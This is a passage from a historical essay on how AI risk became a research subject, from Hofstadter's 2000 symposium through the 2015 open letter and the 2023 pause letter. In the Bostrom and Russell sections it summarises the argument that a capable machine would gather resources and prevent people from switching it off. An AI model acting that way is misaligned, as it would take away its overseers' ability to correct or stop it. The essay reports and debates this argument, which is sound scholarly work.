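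### The Stanford symposium of April 2000

Hofstadter began organising public discussions of these questions, with a symposium at Indiana University in 1999 and a larger one at Stanford on 1 April 2000, less than a month after Joy's essay began to circulate. The announcement, which Engelbart (2000) circulated as *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, listed Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, Bill Joy and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, as the main speakers. It described the futures in Kurzweil's and Moravec's recent books as "surrealistic" but said the books were "not the works of crackpots".

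The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, an audience member's report from four days later, put the attendance at 700 to 800. Hofstadter told the audience that he had invited people who already took machine minds seriously because he did not want another debate about whether a computer could be conscious. He wanted to know who "we" would be in 2093 or 2493. Being replaced by intelligent machines is close to the ordinary course of life if they are humanity's descendants as great-great-grandchildren are, but it is extinction if they are not.

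Moravec already looked forward to such machines, which he called "mind children". According to a transcript of his talk, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he attributed people's apprehension largely to a fear of change. He put the possibility of stopping the technologies at "essentially zero", because they needed no special materials and each small improvement let one company grow at another's expense. He said an engineered disease might do considerable damage, but a thousand times as many people would then work against it. He was answering Joy here, and he gave Hofstadter no reason to think that people would still matter. Fear of change is also a poor description of Hofstadter's worry, since he could say exactly which change he feared and why.

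During the discussion, Kurzweil made fun of Joy by reading out an invented press release in which Joy gave up all hardware and software development in case it harmed the world. Everyone laughed, including the report's author, who otherwise sympathised with Joy. About half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that developing everything without restraint would probably be naive, but he did not specify what he would restrain. Holland teased both sides and seemed to the report's author to think the whole subject premature.

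The Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* called the symposium the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years. But Hofstadter told the report's author afterwards that he had heard nothing new. This may have been partly his own doing, because he had invited mainly people who expected machine minds, and they discussed when those minds would arrive and whether anyone could stop them. A sceptic might have challenged his assumption that a machine's success would make human minds less profound.

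### The meeting at Google in 2014

In May 2014 Hofstadter spoke to about 20 of Google's AI engineers at the company's headquarters. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had recently left Microsoft to help lead Google's work on machine intelligence, organised the meeting. Mitchell, a computer scientist who had written her doctoral thesis on analogy-making under Hofstadter, went with him. She described the visit in "Terrified", the prologue to her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019).

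Several of the engineers said they had gone into AI after reading *Gödel, Escher, Bach* when they were young. Hofstadter told them he was terrified. He admitted he had been "dead wrong" about chess, described his experience with EMI, and said he found it horrifying that people were "rushing ahead blindly and deliriously" in creating these things. Mitchell took her quotations from a later interview with him, and she vouched that they matched the content and tone of what he said in the room. They are good evidence of his views but may not be the exact words the engineers heard.

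Mitchell thought the audience looked mystified and even embarrassed. Nothing Hofstadter described frightened them, and much of it was old news to them. Several of the engineers predicted that AI would reach a general human level within about 30 years, in large part through Google's own work. Hofstadter could have accepted that forecast completely without feeling any better, because he wanted them to see why the event was dreadful and they were only telling him when it would happen.

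Mitchell herself left confused. She knew Kurzweil's writings had troubled Hofstadter, but she had not realised how strongly he felt. She came to think he was mainly afraid that intelligence, creativity and perhaps consciousness would be too easy to produce, and that the human spirit would turn out to be a "bag of tricks". She thought this worried him more than AI becoming too clever, invasive or malicious. Such a fear explains the engineers' puzzlement well, because people who build AI systems usually hear complaints that the systems will fail or do harm.

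However, it leaves out that Hofstadter also told them people might become "relics" and that he didn't want this to happen in his children's lifetime. He was very sceptical of Kurzweil's timetable but worried that it might be right and that people would notice too late. He therefore already had the fear of being overtaken nine years before it made news.

### Doubts in print and alarm in private

Readers could not have guessed from Hofstadter's essays how worried he was. In The Atlantic in January 2018, he criticised Google's translation program for processing text without understanding or imagining anything. He wrote, "It doesn't even know that words stand for things" (quoted in Brooks, 2023, *‘Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed’*).

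In June 2022 The Economist published Hofstadter's *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He began by calling the achievements of neural networks astonishing. But he had also asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, some deliberately absurd questions. When he asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it gave a time in hours and minutes. He concluded that GPT-3 was clueless and did not even know that it was clueless. Agüera y Arcas was much more impressed by LaMDA, Google's language model. After long conversations with it, he thought it could follow social situations and model what other people were thinking.

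*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objected that GPT-3 imitates whatever kind of text its instructions suggest. It could reject an absurd question, for instance with "yo be real", if told to do so. Another reader was not convinced, because GPT-3 had learned from text on the internet, where people often admit that they don't know something. Hofstadter was right that a sensible person needs no such instruction, but because an instruction was enough for GPT-3, his examples were a poor guide to what the next models would do.

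A year later he had changed his mind. He told Kim in June 2023 that computers had been reaching goals he had thought unreachable, faster and faster, from chess and Go to translation, answering difficult questions and even poetry. He called it traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had expected computers to approach the human mind slowly and from below, and had never imagined they would overtake it. Now he thought this might take five years or twenty, but admitted he had no way of knowing.

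His reasoning about these systems followed from his old theory of meaning. In the 1960s he had written a program that made sentences from randomly chosen words. He thought the words meant nothing because the program did not use them to keep track of anything in the world. He argued that when a system uses its symbols consistently to track real things over a long time, people should grant that the symbols mean something. If there is meaning, he reasoned, there are ideas, and therefore thinking and some degree of consciousness. He still saw bad mistakes, though they were becoming rarer. ChatGPT, for example, had given him a false proof that 3n + 1 is odd for every whole number n, although it equals 4 when n is 1.

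The last steps of this argument are the weakest. A system might use words reliably without having any experiences, and many people reject Hofstadter's philosophical position that thinking always brings some consciousness. His fear of being overtaken does not depend on that position, because a machine could outdo people at nearly everything without being conscious.

He also would never have expected deep thinking from a network without loops. When a language model chooses its next word, signals pass through its layers in one direction only. The model does read its own earlier words before it chooses another, but this is a much simpler kind of loop than he had in mind. He wondered whether the human mind was less complex than he had supposed when he wrote his books. He said the models made him feel inferior, almost as if people deserved to be eclipsed for being so forgetful and inconsistent.

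David Brooks, a columnist for The New York Times, had enjoyed the 2018 essay because it reassured him. After hearing about the podcast, he called Hofstadter, who said ChatGPT was scaring the daylights out of him. Hofstadter said AI could now reliably find the essence of a situation by analogy, which it could not do two years earlier. In his July 2023 column, Brooks replied that the programs were only piggybacking on human thought and had none of the joys and failures that teach people wisdom. He still believed this when he finished the column, but "a lot less fervently" than the week before.

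People on technology forums had widely shared Hofstadter's criticisms of language models and treated him as an authority on their limits, but the interview received little attention at first. His alarm surprised many readers, although Mitchell had described it in a book four years earlier. One explanation is that people who doubted the models found his criticisms useful but not his fear. Hofstadter also contributed to the difference in attention by publishing his doubts in magazines with large readerships and expressing his fear mostly at meetings, in conversation and on a podcast.

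When Hofstadter's fear did spread, some readers interpreted it in terms of their own. *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described his beliefs as similar to those of many people who work on existential risk. He had said it was conceivable that AI would destroy humanity. He thought the alternative was that people would survive but become as insignificant as cockroaches are to people now. He hated that outcome, though someone who worries only about extinction would consider it a success of sorts.

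### Why Mitchell did not share the fear

Mitchell had worked with Hofstadter for decades and agreed with him about the importance of analogy. In 2014 she thought general human-level AI was more than a century away. She found Kurzweil's books largely ridiculous because he argued from the exponential growth of computing power, but neither software nor the understanding of intelligence was growing at that rate. She also recalled a failed American military project to recreate the intelligence of a cat. Still, she took the Google engineers' optimism seriously enough to re-examine her view, and wrote the book partly as a result.

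Her findings made her think that programs often succeed in ways that should not be called understanding. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature* retells one example, in which a program that sorted photographs by whether they contained animals had learned to look for blurry backgrounds. Photographers usually focus on the animal, so this worked on the test photographs, but it would fail on a sharp picture of a dog in a field.

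Mitchell's forecast has held up poorly because engineers made rapid progress without first understanding intelligence. Similar objections to Joy's date of 2030 failed for the same reason. One failed project about cats was also not strong evidence for her forecast. Her observation about shortcuts has held up better, because a program can still give right answers for reasons that will not hold elsewhere.

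Mitchell still studies what AI systems lack. In March 2026 she told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that people need models of the world to deal with new situations, and that she did not think language models had this capacity yet. She thought science fiction had led people to take extreme scenarios more seriously than they perhaps should. She also objected to prominent people describing AI systems as sentient, devious or scheming, and complained that politicians were making policy on that basis.

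But she told Riley that many old worries had come true, and she singled out Weizenbaum's fear that people would see these systems as human, trust them too much and give up control to them. She called his book incredible and prescient. She therefore found Weizenbaum's warning more useful than her teacher's, perhaps because people can misuse a shallow machine today, whether or not anyone ever builds a deep one.

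Her more recent work suggests a better answer to Hofstadter than her forecast did. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that AI is a kind of "alien intelligence" that works by mechanisms unlike human ones. She thinks researchers do not yet know how to measure it, and wants them to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. If she is right about the mechanisms, a program that writes like a poet reveals little about how poets write, just as Deep Blue revealed little about how Kasparov played. People could then still believe that the human mind is as deep as Hofstadter once thought.

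This reply does not address the fear of being overtaken, because a machine that thinks in an alien way can still prove more theorems and compose more popular songs than people can. It also requires Hofstadter to care about how people create as well as what they create, though he had learned from the Eastman experiment that even experts may be unable to hear the difference between human and machine music.

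Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist who grew up on *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, thinks Hofstadter's alarm was an honest response to the evidence. He wrote in *LLMs and self-referentiality* (Aaronson, September 2026) that AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge. Nobody had to build self-reference into them. They learned to talk about themselves just as they learned to talk about plate tectonics, as a by-product of learning to predict text. He concluded that intelligence had come by a path that the book's outlook would have considered "far too cheap and simple", and praised Hofstadter for not inventing reasons why it didn't count.

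Aaronson acknowledged that strange loops might emerge in a trained model, since Hofstadter had never said that engineers must design them. He also allowed that self-reference might have something to do with consciousness, which remains mysterious. But "cheap" describes the training program better than the trained model. The program can be short, but it produces a network of billions of numbers shaped by an enormous amount of human writing. Hofstadter was afraid that a small chip would match Chopin, whereas these systems are large and dependent on the people whose work they learned from.

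### A warning without a request

Kim asked Hofstadter whether anything in history had similarly frightened clever people, and he immediately answered "fire". When she asked what people could learn from it, he suggested caution but added that they might already have set the forest on fire. He saw no way back. Hofstadter also mentioned that Geoffrey Hinton partly regretted his life's work. By then, Hinton was giving specific warnings in public.

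Hofstadter was still scared two years later. In an interview that June, *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (Horgan, 2025), he said his fear had spread from ChatGPT to all of today's AI and its seemingly unstoppable momentum. He compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and accelerates for fun. In about 1993 he had written an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", and a few years later he changed the year to 2093. Now he wondered whether it should be 2033. He told Horgan that cognitive science had become only a small part of what he did, and that he spent most of his time on art, music and other things he found beautiful.

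Hofstadter told the Google engineers how he felt about their work, but a listener who agreed with every word could not have known whether to resign, work more slowly or choose another problem. Weizenbaum had named projects he thought people should refuse. Joy never listed the research he wanted to end, but he did ask scientists to take an oath.

Hofstadter's fear of being overtaken implies a request to slow down, though he did not phrase it as one. He told Kim that handing over to more intelligent successors might be acceptable if it took hundreds of years, and that drivers in fog should slow down. A laboratory could act on that by delaying its next model, and governments could try to make other laboratories do the same.

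The fear that creativity is easy to mechanize is much harder to act on. A company could decline to sell a program that composes music, but everyone would still know that such a program was possible. Researchers could have protected Hofstadter's belief only by never testing it, and he did not ask for that. He had spent his career trying to find out how minds work, and a scientist who does this has to accept that the answer may be disappointing. People can still choose to value a mazurka because a human wrote it, but AI researchers cannot make that choice for them.

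His influence on research is easier to see in the questions people took up. The philosopher David Chalmers began thinking about an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, as a graduate student in Hofstadter's laboratory in the early 1990s, though it felt to him like his own idea. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) listed Hofstadter's two symposia among the few times academics had discussed the subject.

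## How long-term risk became a research subject, 2008 to 2017

Most of the speakers at Hofstadter's symposia already expected machine minds. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, put similar questions to mainstream AI researchers. As president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, he commissioned a panel on AI's long-term future and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Sebastian Thrun, the inventor of Nursebot Pearl, as well as Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later objected publicly to fears of superintelligence.

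Horvitz explained why he convened the panel in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). He felt that AI researchers would eventually have to make some sort of statement, because technology enthusiasts were growing louder and other people were very worried about intelligent machines. He thought technologists were replacing religion, with ideas that resembled the Rapture. The panel therefore began as a reply to people outside the field, both Kurzweil's admirers and those who were afraid.

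The members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on rules for recombinant DNA research in 1975. Horvitz and Selman's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), played down the resemblance. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their experiments, because a new technique was developing fast. AI researchers were openly disappointed by the pace of their progress, and the report proposed no pause.

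Most members doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. But David McAllester, who chaired the group studying these questions, was much less doubtful. In a 2009 blog post called *The Singularity*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that McAllester had told him machines could outthink people within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. McAllester expected computers first to converse easily with people, and later to improve themselves repeatedly.

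The panel asked for research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Some members also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could estimate how likely one was. Yet the group suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were improbable. Scientists should be more careful about reassuring people when they have not defined an event well enough to estimate its probability.

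The panel's other requests concerned nearer problems, such as privacy, legal liability and malicious software that could learn about its victims. It also asked about the effects of machines that appear to care about people. Horvitz had recently demonstrated a program that questioned patients about their symptoms through an on-screen face. When a mother said her child had diarrhoea, it replied, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." A physician told Horvitz that this was a great idea, because he had no time for it himself. Weizenbaum had wanted people to correct that kind of failing in doctors before bringing in a machine, whereas the panel recommended studying the machine's effects.

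Tom Mitchell, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the newspaper that he had gone to Asilomar thinking Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. He left wanting to speak out more, but about the vast amounts of data organisations were collecting on people's lives.

The chairs' report was still titled *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* when a book reprinted it in 2012. Horvitz then persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year study of AI's effects, with a new panel every five years. His founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), listed loss of control as one of 18 topics. He also treated public fear as a risk to be managed. He wrote that people's anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and asked whether they might slow or shut down research that would help humanity. He expected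 that delays in using AI, for instance in hospitals, would continue to do more harm than the dangers some people feared.

### The public case in 2014

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, made the case for more research in The Independent on 1 May 2014, in an article written with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, was prompted by a new Hollywood film. They argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that machines with superhuman intelligence could improve their own design. They wrote that AI's short-term impact would depend on who controlled it, and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all".

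They compared the state of research to humanity receiving a message from superior aliens who planned to arrive in a few decades, and replying that it would leave the lights on. The comparison is a little unfair, because the aliens gave a date and nobody had one for AI. But the writers were asking for very little. They complained that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem. Even a fairly small chance of disaster would justify some more.

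Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published the full argument that summer in his book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goal, so a very capable machine could have the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. He also argued that almost any goal would give a machine reasons to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off. The paperclip machine, for example, would make no more paperclips once it was off. If such a machine improved itself quickly, people might not notice that its goal was wrong until it was too powerful to correct. Bostrom concluded that people had to work out how to control the machine before they built it.

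Bostrom's argument is Wiener's bottle factory example with a much more capable machine in charge. It is weakest on how quickly AI will develop, because people would have more chances to find and fix faults if they developed it gradually. Bostrom did not claim that the danger was near, and wrote that his argument did not require AI to be "on the threshold of a big breakthrough".

Some of the people who objected seem to have missed this. In November 2014 the website Edge.org published a discussion called "The Myth of AI". The institute where Yudkowsky worked, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014). It suggested that several participants had misunderstood the standard argument and had probably not had time to read the book.

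### Puerto Rico, the open letter and the grants

Tegmark had recently helped found the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The institute invited leading AI researchers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), no journalists attended, and participants agreed not to share one another's remarks without permission. Horvitz, Selman, Russell and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind helped organise the meeting. The programme opened with law and economics, and did not turn to whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction until the second evening.

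Selman gave one of the talks that evening. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist to the panel. He thought a good fraction of researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. But they did not agree on what to do. He believed AI researchers could agree on a ban on autonomous lethal drones, but that it would be much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which already existed. He preferred to add safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or separate AI modules to monitor it. He told his colleagues that this offered "many interesting research opportunities", which probably appealed to them more than Joy's warning had.

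The open letter followed on 11 January. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, reported over 70 initial signatories, and thousands more people signed later. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, as well as Hawking, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Etzioni.

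The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended "expanded research" to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction. Joy had called for relinquishment, which would have required many of his readers to give up their work. The letter did not call for anyone to stop work, and a person could sign it without believing that superintelligence was possible. The signatures are therefore weak evidence that AI researchers shared Bostrom's fears, but much better evidence that safety had become a respectable research subject. AAAI's own magazine printed the letter that December, crediting it to Russell, Thomas Dietterich (then AAAI's president) and colleagues.

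Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had spoken in Puerto Rico, and on 15 January he gave the institute $10 million for research. According to CSER, most of it was for technical work on AI. Musk said he was donating because leading AI researchers had said safety was important. Nearly 300 teams applied. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced 37 winning projects, which would share about $7 million over up to three years. Musk's gift supplied about $6 million of this, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The institute kept Musk's other $4 million for later.

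Researchers on three projects, at Berkeley, Oxford and elsewhere, tried to have AI systems learn what people want by watching what they do. The system observes someone's choices and works out which goal would best explain them, so the programmer doesn't have to write the goal down. A household robot that saw its owner step around the cat every morning could infer, without being told, that the cat mattered. The method addresses Wiener's worry about badly stated purposes, but people also make mistakes and act on bad habits, so the system has to distinguish what they want from what they do.

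Dietterich's project was on systems that recognise situations their designers hadn't anticipated. Manuela Veloso, another member of the 2008 panel, received money to make AI systems explain their decisions, as Buchanan had suggested in 1976. Other grants went to economics and to human control of weapons, and the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge received £1 million between them, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

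Several people who signed the letter, including Russell, received grants under the programme that followed it. They had to compete for the money, and there is nothing improper in scientists seeking funds to study a danger. But the grants help explain why this warning met less resistance than Joy's.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the research might not help, which it considered the biggest risk. It also saw some risk of provoking counterproductive regulation, though it expected the grants to reduce that risk on balance. It noticed that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. One possible reason was the small budgets. The institute had advised finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. The gap was unfortunate because deep learning produced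 the systems that people worry about now. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was one of the advisers who reviewed first-round applications.

### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a larger meeting at Asilomar and asked participants to agree on principles for AI. The organisers surveyed them beforehand, revised a draft, collected comments from small groups and then polled everyone on each version. According to the institute, the final list contained 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of attendees.

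The principles went further than the letter. They named catastrophic and existential risks, and one held that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. Another called for "strict safety and control measures" on systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves, which had been Joy's central fear. Joy had wanted people to forgo such technologies, but the principle allowed them under controls it did not describe. A 90% threshold also favours principles that most of the people present could follow without changing their work.

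Bill Hibbard thought the Asilomar principles provided for too little transparency. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* (Hibbard, 2017), he pointed out that only two of them covered it, one for the causes of harm and the other for judicial decisions. He expected many actions of advanced systems to be too complex and subtle for people to notice, so he thought the public also needed to know what the systems were for and how they worked. This was a good objection, because explaining a harm afterward doesn't help people who never notice the harm.

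### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng had led AI projects at Stanford and Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's February 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now".

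Ng had a technical reason for thinking the problem was so distant. Translation programs had been trained on far more matching English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people did. He concluded that human learning worked very differently and that human-level AI would need significantly different methods. He was right that human learning was different, but, as with Melanie Mitchell's forecast, engineers made rapid progress even though the difference remained.

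Andrew Ng wrote in a later Quora answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, that nearly all the value of deep learning still came from hand-labelled data. He hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data but could not predict when it would come. Language models that learn mostly from unlabelled text arrived within a few years.

Ng also worried that leaders were spending resources on "a phantom" while AI threatened people's jobs. This was his best argument, because attention is limited and job losses were a more certain problem. But Musk's programme was private and small, and one of its grants paid for a study of AI's economic effects. Ng also kept describing the danger as software that turns evil or becomes sentient, although Bostrom's paperclip machine would be dangerous without malice or feelings. Samuel had similarly answered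 Wiener by denying that machines have a will.

The first report of Horvitz's hundred-year study, in September 2016, took a similar position. Its panel, chaired by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The report mostly discussed how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030, in areas such as transport and health care, and called for more funding to study AI's effects on society. Bostrom could have accepted the finding about imminence, but not the panel's further view that superhuman robots were probably not even possible.

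### What Etzioni's survey measured

Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter with data. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, an honour for researchers with long records of achievement. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results for the 80 fellows who replied:

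| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni reported in MIT Technology Review that September that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so counted 92.5% of the answers as support for this view. He also printed comments from the fellows. One called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and the Donald Trump of AI, a comment repeated in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*.

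Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the survey had not asked about threats. Russell had been one of the fellows who answered "more than 25 years", and was astonished to be counted among the unworried. They observed that the same numbers could support the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They also compared the risk to climate change, which people do not ignore just because its worst effects are decades away.

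They were right about this, but their own evidence was thinner than they made it sound. They cited *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a poll for which Vincent Müller and Bostrom had contacted the 100 most cited AI researchers. Only 29 replied. More than half of them gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity, but "bad" includes many outcomes less severe than extinction.

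Etzioni apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump and said that Bostrom had accepted his apology. He did not defend his inference from the survey, and wrote that he and Bostrom still differed on many details and that "time will tell". He had signed the 2015 letter, but it did not mention extinction, so he was consistent in continuing to object to talk of extinction. In 2017 he told Discover, in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, that Musk's obsession with the subject was a distraction.

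### The objections Russell heard

Russell collected his colleagues' objections in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Some told him that superhuman AI was impossible. He found this strange from people who had spent their careers trying to build intelligent machines, and compared the Stanford panel to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would be no cure. Dafoe and Russell had already answered the objection with the example of Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within 24 hours. The example shows that an eminent expert can be wrong, but experts have also correctly dismissed many other ideas.

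When people said it was too soon to worry, Russell replied that nobody would wait if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years. He also revised Ng's comparison so that people were already planning to move the whole human race to Mars and had given no thought to what they would breathe there. This version is fairer to a field that openly aims at human-level AI. But it doesn't settle whether anyone in 2015 knew enough about the eventual machines to prepare for them, which was the more practical half of Ng's complaint.

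Other colleagues said that people could switch a dangerous machine off. Russell answered, as Bostrom had, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would foresee this and prevent it. Others complained that critics ignored AI's benefits. Dafoe and Russell compared this to accusing engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting that nuclear power stations produce cheap electricity.

Russell's usual way of presenting the problem made it easier for colleagues to accept. In a passage quoted in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he compared control of AI to containment in nuclear fusion, which fusion researchers regard as one of the main problems of their field. Fusion researchers can work on containment without criticising fusion, and by the same reasoning a student could choose AI safety as a thesis topic without breaking with a supervisor. Weizenbaum's students might have had to make that break. *When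 Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that 48% of the machine learning researchers surveyed wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks.

This approach had a drawback, because research on controlling AI also helps make it commercially useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano, who had led one of the projects in the 2015 programme, and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method in which people compared pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and the program learned what they preferred. The method answered Ng's doubt that anyone could work on the problem productively. Companies later used methods of this kind to make language models follow instructions, which made the models safer to talk to and much easier to sell. Neither the letter nor the principles specified what evidence should lead a laboratory to delay such a product.

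## The signed warnings of 2023 to 2026 and the replies

Researchers could sign the 2015 letter or endorse the Asilomar principles without interrupting their work. In a new letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised both, asked some of them to stop. The letter was dated eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety rules to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".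 The letter described an "out-of-control race" to build minds that not even their creators could understand, and objected to leaving decisions about building them to "unelected tech leaders".

This request was much narrower than Joy's. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop AI research in general, or the use of products already on sale. But the limit was vague because OpenAI had not disclosed the size of GPT-4 or the computing power used to train it. A competitor could not be sure when it had exceeded the limit, and an outsider could not check.

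The letter pointed out that society had paused other technologies, including human cloning and gain-of-function research, in which biologists give microbes new abilities. These examples show that people can decline to do something they know how to do, but such pauses don't always last. The United States stopped funding some gain-of-function work in 2014 and resumed in 2017. Human cloning may also have been easier to pause because it was not the main product of any large company.

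The *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) also cited the Franck Report and Leo Szilard's petition, in which scientists argued unsuccessfully in 1945 against using the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. The comparison is a little generous to the letter, because the scientists of 1945 had worked on the bomb, while few of the letter's best-known signers were building models like GPT-4.

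Those signers included Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) announced that Bengio, Mila's founder, had signed too. Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generation company Stability AI, signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. Geoffrey Hinton, who still worked for Google, did not sign, and later said that he had not wanted to criticise companies in public until he left. Yann LeCun denied a report that he had signed and wrote that he disagreed with the letter's premise. The institute lists 31,810 signatures.

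### What the early signers wanted

Before it published the letter, the institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry. Two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, asked some of the first signers why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses, then nearly every other early signer connected with MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions, 21 through in-person interviews and the rest through forms. The interviewees read and approved how the paper represented them.

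Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and only a few shared the institute's focus on existential risk. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. One signer admitted not having read the whole letter.

The signers thought AI companies were moving too fast and wanted somebody to notice. Some hoped the letter would give a cautious company an excuse to slow down. Others were addressing regulators, or a public that they thought saw AI as either a toy or a monster. Benjamin Kuipers, who had complained about Weizenbaum's tone in the 1970s and taken Joy's warning seriously, thought a pause was unlikely because no company trusted the others to stop as well. He did not believe the companies wanted to destroy the world.

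Interviewees repeatedly brought up older warnings. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, cited Wiener on machines that pursue the purpose people gave them instead of the one they meant. Others mentioned ELIZA and worried that people would become attached to much more capable chatbots. A professor of robot ethics was angry that Kenyan workers had screened disturbing material for Meta with little psychological support. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few whose main worry was extinction, and he argued that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build such systems.

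About a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec contacted contributed, and MIT was over-represented. Signers with reservations may also have been keener to explain themselves than those who simply agreed, so the study cannot show what all 30,000 signers believed. But it found that some of the people whose names gave the letter credibility did not expect a catastrophe, so the letter should not be cited as a list of experts who did. Vardi's signature drew attention to a concern he had, but a reader who saw only the list would have credited him with opinions he rejected.

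### Why the company heads signed in May

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a much shorter text, the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

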